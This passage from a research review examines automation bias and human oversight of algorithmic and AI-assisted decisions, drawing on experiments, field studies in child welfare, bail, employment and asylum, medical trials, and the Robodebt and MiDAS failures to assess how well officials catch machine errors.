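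Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. One experiment in their set illustrates this with two tasks that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they must have rejected at least 5 percent of its correct answers. People classified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors.

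Beating the better of the person and the AI is a demanding standard. An agency may not know in advance whether its officers or its agent will be more accurate, and the law may require it to keep the officers involved. The comparison with people alone is then more useful, and people did better on average with AI than without it. Vaccaro and colleagues would rather researchers studied how to divide the work so that the AI does only the parts it does better. Only three of the experiments had tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to be strong evidence.

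Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice, and never revealed the right answers. In the ten of the 74 papers that gave this feedback, the average effect of combining a person with an AI, measured against the better of the two alone, was +0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback. The difference was largest where the AI also explained its advice, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

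The objection is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only 24 of the 370 results combined feedback and explanations, and the interval for their average includes zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Officials, recruiters and an algorithm that counts dots

Students and paid online workers have little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Many of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job, as they did in all four studies without the bias.

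Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and both groups followed it about equally. This rules out a special deference to machines in that setting, but not a general tendency to follow advice, which is what would matter to a claimant.

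In their second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had discriminated, had made the civil servants more alert, though it is not known how long any such effect will last.

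In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively. They trusted and followed a mock crime-prediction system when it agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. A reviewer who behaves this way can catch errors that surprise her, but not errors she would have made herself. For example, if an officer reviewing an agent's decisions on claims is suspicious of people who change jobs often, she may check the agent's approvals of their claims but sign its refusals without reading them.

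The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments with professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed in an arithmetic task or repaid money in a game. One group decided alone. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants knew which AI they had, and those with the generic one read a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

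The professionals followed both systems equally, but not very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Without advice, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, they took on its bias and discriminated against women and against Italians.

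Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and say that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their regressions support that explanation only in part, because personal preferences influenced the choices about equally with and without an AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination, which seems better supported. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness.

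People may not notice that advice is poor even when it is flawed in the same way every time. In *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), online workers had 60 seconds to look at a picture containing between 942 and 3,084 dots and estimate how many there were. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm counted dots in three patches at the edge, where there were fewer, so its estimate was always far too low. After 16 rounds, many participants had still not worked out how much to trust it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, the team wrote that people "cannot verify the algorithm's quality". The later version makes a weaker claim because a further experiment, in which the pictures sometimes suited the algorithm, showed that people put more weight on its advice when it was good.

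Some participants also saw where the patches were. They followed the algorithm less, but their estimates were no better. Walter (2023) concludes in *Human Oversight Done Right* that recognising bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. An officer might know that the agent mishandles claimants with two employers and still not know what a particular one earned.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

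The clearest data on what experts do when the machine is wrong come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

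| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The third column shows the catch rate, which for the most experienced group is close to the invented officers' 40 percent. But the radiologists also gave a wrong rating in 18 to 20 percent of cases where the suggestion was right, about ten times the officers' false override rate. The last column shows the break-even formula applied to these figures. If 30 percent of the suggestions had been wrong, the most experienced radiologists would have been right in about 71 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent if they had accepted every suggestion. Mammogram ratings leave more room for disagreement than wage records do, so an officer's false override rate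 should be lower than a radiologist's.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The important threshold was 25 percent. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across it to agree with the AI, 29 times correctly and 38 times incorrectly. The paper reports the 38 incorrect changes as an automation bias rate of 7 percent. Its denominator includes the assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the chance that bad advice overturned a correct judgement must have been higher. Time pressure did not change how often the experts made these incorrect changes, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

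Trials with language models have reproduced the basic effect. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial with ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which the team ran in Pakistan that summer. Doctors with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's advice. The researchers offered one group error-free advice and planted errors in the other group's advice on three of the six cases.

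According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors with faulty advice averaged 73.3 percent and the others 84.9 percent. If the whole 11.6-point difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower. AI-Rx calls the result a 14-point reduction "from AI exposure". The larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment, but the wording is misleading because both groups had AI. The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done without AI.

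Other experiments include that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites one in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided. It also reports that correct advice made a right decision ten times as probable. That figure must refer to the odds, unless the participants were hardly ever right without advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested language models on rare blood disorders. The models' suggestions helped less experienced doctors and made no difference to specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

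Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 American physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which doctors with AI beat doctors without it but again did not clearly beat the AI alone. In the first, on treatment decisions, the doctors with AI also took longer than those without it.

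Among the older findings, errors of commission are the best confirmed with current systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. The trials with planted errors could not have detected a decline in vigilance or a tendency to miss rare errors, because a doctor who sees six cases, three of them with bad advice, doesn't work long enough to get bored, and the errors aren't rare.

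### Remedies and what they cost

Explaining the advice is the most popular remedy but one of the least successful. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations across their 106 experiments. The police officers and the dot counters did no better with explanations, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they can increase trust in wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A paragraph of sensible reasons for refusing a claim may not make the draft that easy to check, but showing the register entry beside it probably would.

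Confidence scores made no significant difference in the meta-analysis either. A more elaborate warning has worked in at least one randomised trial with a current model. In that trial, 72 doctors trained in AI saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating produced by three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the colours. The colours were also unusually useful because half the advice was wrong. If an agent were wrong 1 percent of the time, most red ratings could be false alarms, and officers might learn to ignore them.

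Making people decide before they see the advice helps protect their judgement from being anchored by it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this with a forced wait and with advice shown only on request. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less, and liked the most effective ones least. The protection is also incomplete, since the tumour experts had written down their own estimates and still gave up 38 correct ones. The main drawback is the time it takes. If officers had to decide every claim first, the agency would save nothing by having an agent. Having them do so for a random 5 percent of claims, at 20 minutes each, would take about 1,700 hours a year, or roughly the work of one full-time officer.

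A delay takes less staff time. Biermann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at judging an algorithm's quality when it was slower. A 30-second wait on each of 100,000 drafts a year would add up to about 830 hours, although officers can easily do something else while they wait.

Planted errors directly address the problem of rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that several other attempts to make people more watchful failed. A short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback did help, and people stayed watchful for a while after targets became rare again. The agency could do the same with 50 test drafts at the start of a week. Mixing planted errors into ordinary work would take more effort. To raise the share of wrong drafts from 1 to 10 percent, the agency would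 have to add 1,000 wrong drafts to every 10,000, about a tenth more work. Planted errors mostly make officers readier to object, so officers will probably also spoil more correct drafts.

Feedback is one of the better-supported remedies. In the dot experiment, which assigned feedback at random, people who learned the true number after each round followed the bad algorithm less and made better estimates. Walter recommends that regulators test this remedy along with human oversight, and Biermann and colleagues note that Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention feedback. The dot counters got an exact answer within seconds, but a benefits officer learns that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later, and hardly ever learns that an approval was wrong. Planting known errors in the advice she checks would give her immediate feedback.

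Every doctor in the trial in Pakistan had general training in AI, but this did not prevent the damage. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may still have reduced it.

Accountability seems to reduce errors if people are accountable for the right thing. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their flight simulation again and told students they would have to justify some part of their performance. Students who had to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer automation errors. An agency that questions officers about their weekly number of drafts but never about wrong drafts is holding them accountable for speed.

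### How far these results carry over to an office

Most of the experiments were short. The dot counters took 14 minutes on average, and the American physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Little was at stake, since a dot counter lost two cents if a guess was 100 dots further off. An officer may check a draft more carefully if she has met the claimant or fears a complaint, and less carefully if she has already checked 4,000 drafts.

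The experimenters also chose how often the machine was wrong, usually far more often than an office would tolerate. Frequent errors make people more watchful, so catch rates from such trials are probably too high for an agent that errs in 1 percent of cases. The low stakes in these trials have the opposite effect, reducing catch rates by an unknown amount.

Nearly all the randomised trials with doctors and language models used written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. One exception, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, involved real patients. The researchers could not tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's summary, and took this as compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply copied it. The trial did not test what doctors did when a summary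 was wrong, so this finding shows little about errors.

Berger and colleagues cite a further criticism, that in some experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not have identified the right answer from what was on the screen. A low catch rate in such an experiment would not prove that people had been careless, because the result also depends on what they were shown.

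## Field studies of officials and clinicians who can override a system

Experiments show what people do with wrong advice during an hour or so of mostly simulated work. To learn what they do in their real jobs, researchers usually rely on office records. Many of these records show how often staff overrode a system, but few show whether they were right to.

A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking it. Researchers can tell the difference only if they know which outputs were wrong, either from a system fault discovered later or from what happened to the people affected.

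Field studies often lack outcomes for some of the people who matter most. A judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have returned to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses county records about the family to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

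For a time, some of these scores were wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros where the family had a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores so they could compare the score each worker saw with the correct one. Their data cover 11,802 calls on which staff had a free choice. An experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant giving child protection workers false scores.

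The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but the calls they chose changed. Of the calls that a correct score would have flagged as mandatory, they investigated 58 percent before and 71 percent after.

They also noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and 15 percent of the rest.

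Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the calls that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all flagged calls. They may have been right to reject some correct flags, because the score covers only part of what a worker has to consider. Below the highest scores, an overestimate made little difference to what workers did.

This study is the strongest field evidence for human discretion, because it combines real cases, experienced staff and known machine errors. But it judged the workers' decisions against the corrected score, which is also only a forecast. Nobody visited the families whose calls the workers dropped, so the study can't show how many children they wrongly left without help. Most of the errors in the scores were also small.

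The county's workers were well placed to catch the tool's errors. They heard the call, could open the records that the tool had misread, and had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. An officer at the hypothetical benefits agency who sees only the agent's letter would have neither a call nor records to check it against.

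### A randomised trial with bail judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

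*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which the judge received the assessment in only some cases. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, which made the assignment essentially random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 of the cases. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

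| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge and algorithm disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. A court that gave every judge the recommendation would record an override rate of about 25 percent, but could not tell from that rate how much the algorithm had influenced the judges' decisions.

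To find out whether the recommendation made decisions more accurate, the researchers had to account for outcomes the court never observes. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misbehaves or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved, and the court can see only the first kind of error. Random assignment solves this problem because both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave if released. If one group has more of these people among those released than the other does, it should have correspondingly fewer among those who had to post bail.

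Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the judge releases 750 in each. Without the algorithm, 600 of those released behave and 150 don't. With it, 620 behave and 130 don't. The judge therefore wrongly releases 20 fewer people and demands bail from 20 fewer people who would have behaved. This is 40 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, although nobody knows the total number of errors in either group.

In the real data, the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. Ben-Michael and colleagues also separated the cases where the algorithm recommended bail from those where it recommended release, and found no clear sign in either group that the judge's overrides were correct.

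The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. This is harder, because the algorithm would have released some people from whom the judge demanded bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. So the researchers calculated the best and worst results compatible with the data. Even at best, the algorithm would have demanded bail unnecessarily from more people than the judge did. Its total error rate for new violent crime was also significantly higher than the judge's.

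The judge's advantage depends on the weight given to each error. For violent crime, the judge does better if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least about a third as bad as a wrongful release. If a wrongful release is ten times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail, the results don't support a conclusion either way.

These are interim results from about 40 percent of the trial's cases. The same judge decided cases with and without the assessment, so experience with it may have influenced the decisions made without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges to study how such habits and biases could shift the trial's estimated effect. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the assessment and the assessment alone, while accounting for information in police affidavits.

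### Whether judges' overrides improve on an algorithm

In Dane County, the judge decided at least as well as the algorithm. By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Its data come from one US city, starting in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

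The researchers compared judges instead of running a randomised trial. Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges release more people than others. Because strict and lenient judges receive similar cases, the behaviour of people released by lenient judges helps to show how people detained by strict judges would have behaved if released. The method needs more assumptions than the Dane County trial because it has to extend the pattern to people whom hardly any judge releases.

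The two results can be reconciled, because a judge can be better than the official recommendations at deciding how many people to release and still be poor at choosing which ones. In Dane County, the algorithm did badly mainly because it recommended bail too often. How often it does so depends partly on where the county drew the line between bail and release. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges who depart from the algorithm choose the right people.

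A tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm, so taking discretion away from everyone would lose those improvements. There is some evidence that these judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events. A court could let only its better judges override the algorithm, but it would first need to see enough outcomes from each judge's decisions to tell skill from luck.

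Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct hardly changed. Making students answer for their accuracy reduced automation errors in the flight simulation, but voters may punish a judge for one notorious release and never hear about unnecessary detentions.

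Recommendations may also protect the person who follows them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright thinks this happened because the recommendation changed the consequences of the decision for the judge. If so, a judge may follow a recommendation without believing it is more accurate than their own judgment.

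### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

In 2014 Poland began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. About 30 percent went into the third group, for which job centres could do little. Clerks could change the result, but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

The clerks seldom overrode the system even though many job centres were dissatisfied with it. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider individual cases and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Some offices treated the computer's result as final, while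 others treated it as one part of a wider assessment.

The recorded rate also leaves out some of what the clerks did. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm so seldom corrected it. They found that some clerks worked around it instead, which was possible because clerks had to match each person's spoken answers to fixed options, such as one of 22 obstacles to finding work. A clerk who chose a different option could get a different result without recording an override.

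In a later work, *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on this kind of oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. No one can tell from Poland's system how much each contributed. There is also no reliable count of how many people the algorithm put in the wrong group, so the share of these errors that officials caught is unknown. The government decided to abolish the system by the end of 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against its legal basis.

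Officials override two well-known Spanish systems at similarly low rates. RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and officials disagreed with it in 3.2 percent of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* (2021). VioGén estimates the danger to women who report violence by a partner. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, found in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that police kept its automatic score in 95 percent of cases. Officers could raise the score but not lower it, so the override rate excludes cases in which they thought the score was too high.

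Neither Spanish figure shows whether the officials were careless. A prison officer who agrees with RisCanvi 97 percent of the time may have reached the same view independently, as the judge in Dane County did in 70 percent of cases. To find out, the prison service would have to ask some officers for their own assessment before showing them the score. It could then follow up the prisoners it releases, though it would not know how those it kept in prison would have behaved.

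### British trials of language-model tools

All these systems produce scores or categories. The British government has tested language models, which produce text, on work closer to that of the invented agency. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools, one that summarises interviews with asylum seekers and one that searches official information about their countries of origin. A third tool, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested it in *Consult Evaluation* (2025) on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (Scottish Government, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*).

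| | Interview summaries | Policy search | Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 334 cases with the tool, 95 without | 270 cases with the tool, 214 without | One consultation |
| Errors found | 9% of summaries wrong or incomplete | No measured rate; 5% of surveyed users doubted its accuracy | Reviewers changed the themes of 40% of responses |
| Time | 23 minutes saved per case | 37 minutes saved per case | Median of 23 seconds to review a response; no comparison group |
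| Human check | Specialists checked every summary before officials used it | Officials had to consult the full policy document | One reviewer per response, who saw the AI's themes first |
| Effect on decisions | Similar quality in a sample | Similar quality in a sample | Compared rankings of themes, not policy decisions |

The error rate for the interview summaries is the most useful of these figures. The trial did not measure how often asylum officials would have noticed the errors, because specialists removed the faulty summaries before any official saw them. Without that check, about one summary in eleven would have reached an official with something wrong or missing. The reported saving also does not include the specialists' time.

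The finding that decision quality didn't change is weak. The evaluation does not report how many cases assessors checked. Even if they had checked all 429 cases in the summary trial, and about 10 percent of decisions were unsound, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 7 percentage points. The participating units were chosen for their availability, and officials reported their own times.

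None of the officials interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this isn't strong evidence that there was no influence, since people may not notice it. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. But a summary that leaves out a threat the applicant described could still affect the decision, especially if the official doesn't reread the 50-page transcript. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, reports that the search tool is already available to all asylum decision-makers.

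Reviewers checked all of Consult's work and left its themes unchanged for 60 percent of responses. The average F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the AI found with the share of the AI's themes that the reviewer kept, was 0.76. If the AI assigns themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, the score is 0.8. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers chose identical themes for 62 percent of responses, and their F1 score against each other was 0.81.

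Consult's choices therefore appear to match a reviewer's almost as closely as another person's would. But the reviewers saw its choices already ticked, which probably made them agree more often than they would have with an empty form. The earlier figures also come from a different consultation. Makinson and colleagues plan to use two reviewers per response in future. An even better test would hide the AI's themes from one of them.

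The short review times don't prove that people clicked without reading, because the responses reviewed in less than five seconds averaged 12 words. Those that took over a minute averaged 138 words and received far more changes. Reviewers also noticed themes that the AI missed, marking a response as containing one outside the list 793 times, compared with Consult's 47. They later felt, though, that an earlier, longer list had covered many of these themes.

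The reviewers' changes barely affected the ranking of most themes, but on one of the six questions they swapped the top two. Consult had counted 318 responses for one and 277 for the other, and after review the counts were 250 and 329. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer after review. Makinson and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the changes had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. Reviewers said they would like to check only a share of responses in future, while the UK government has promised that officials will always review how the tool sorts them.

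### Breast screening and the loss of skill

Medicine has better outcome data because hospitals can follow patients whom a doctor sent home. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which AI first rated the risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports that the AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal procedure. False alarms rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 percent, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings.

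Because finding more cancers does not show how many the radiologists missed, the researchers also tracked which women developed cancer before their next screening. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that 1.55 women per 1,000 did so with AI screening and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for being no worse than the usual procedure.

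The MASAI trial tested the screening process as a whole, so it can't show how often radiologists were right or wrong to overrule the AI. It does support selective review, since the AI helped determine which images needed a second reader. The benefits agency could copy that design, but it would also need a way to find missed cases, as later cancer diagnoses did in MASAI. For example, it could freshly investigate a random sample of the claims that the agent rated safe.

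In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5).

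All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study suggests that even experts may lose some skill within months. That would fit Bainbridge's argument about operators who only watch a machine. But the study was observational, and patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres were also busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 examinations, 734 of them with AI, and doctors in a hurry may find fewer growths. The decline needs confirmation from a trial that randomly assigns which doctors get AI.

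If the effect is real, a benefits agency would probably notice it only when the agent was unavailable or wrong. The agency could check by having officers decide a small random share of claims without drafts and comparing the error rate on those claims with the rate before the launch. This would also give officers some practice.

### When overriding added accuracy

Call workers in Allegheny County could see things the tool had got wrong, because a family's history was in the database even when the score treated it as zero. Bail judges had to predict behaviour and had no record where they could look up the right answer. Their experience was also one-sided, because they heard about people who misbehaved after release but never learned which detainees would have behaved. Discretion seems to help most when the person has facts that the system lacks or has misread, and to do harm when the person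 only weighs the same facts differently. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways, and even some judges improved on the algorithm.

By that reasoning, an agency could let officers freely correct facts, such as whose wages the agent used. Before the agency relies on officers' overrides of forecasts, such as whether a claimant will find work soon, it should test whether those overrides improve accuracy.

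An officer's knowledge is of little use if the officer can't act on it. The Polish clerks knew the people in front of them and disliked the algorithm, but they had little time and risked criticism if they changed its answer. An agency also discourages changes if it requires a written reason for every change but none for an approval. Asking for a brief reason in a random sample of changes and approvals would treat the two more equally.

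De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty scores only because they knew what the workers had seen on their screens. If the invented agency overwrites a draft when the officer edits it, it loses that evidence. Keeping the original draft, the records available at the time and the officer's changes would let the agency learn from its faults. For example, if it discovered that the agent had used last year's income limit for three weeks in May, it could count how many of those drafts its officers had corrected.

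## Inquiries into approvals that failed

Office records seldom show which approvals were wrong, but after a public scandal a court or commission can make people explain what they did. The royal commission on Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

To compare failed approvals, it helps to ask what anyone had tested beforehand, what the approver saw and for how long, how the errors became known, and who could have stopped the system. Two of the best-documented failures involved Robodebt and Michigan's unemployment system MiDAS, which followed fixed rules and used no language model. They are still relevant to the invented benefits agency because both systems made decisions about benefits far faster than staff could check them.

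### Robodebt's averaged incomes

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined a programme to recover supposed overpayments, dating back to 2010, from welfare recipients. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The system spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

Averaging gives the wrong monthly figure for anyone whose income changes during the year. Suppose the woman whose employer cut her hours in April earned 3,000 a month until then and 1,000 a month afterwards, when she began to claim. She earned 18,000 over the year, an average of 1,500 a month. She reported every payment correctly, but the average makes it look as though she hid 500 a month for nine months.

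Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. By the end of 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Spending 20 minutes checking each notice would have required about 200 full-time staff.

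According to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, the scheme began with a pilot in early 2015. But a pilot can measure how many debts a system raises and how much money it brings in without establishing whether anyone owed that money. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would not comply with social security law. The government went ahead without changing the law, and the commission later found that the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful.

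Tribunal members struck down averaged debts in numerous cases and several oversight bodies held inquiries, but the Robodebt scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal could cancel only the debt in the case before it, whereas ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. The commission also criticised the Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's office, which were supposed to oversee such programmes, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

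In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). This was the obvious remedy because the method was unlawful, but nobody established which recipients had really been overpaid, so Robodebt's error rate is unknown.

### Michigan's reviews of its fraud findings

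From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed the cases. According to Bridge Michigan, the state had designed MiDAS to operate without human oversight, so in many cases no one approved the accusation.

The state then reviewed the findings in stages. The counts come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

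| Stage | Findings reviewed | Overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, late 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Later review, as of May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 48% |
| Final count, August 2017 | more than 62,000 | about 44,000 | 70% |

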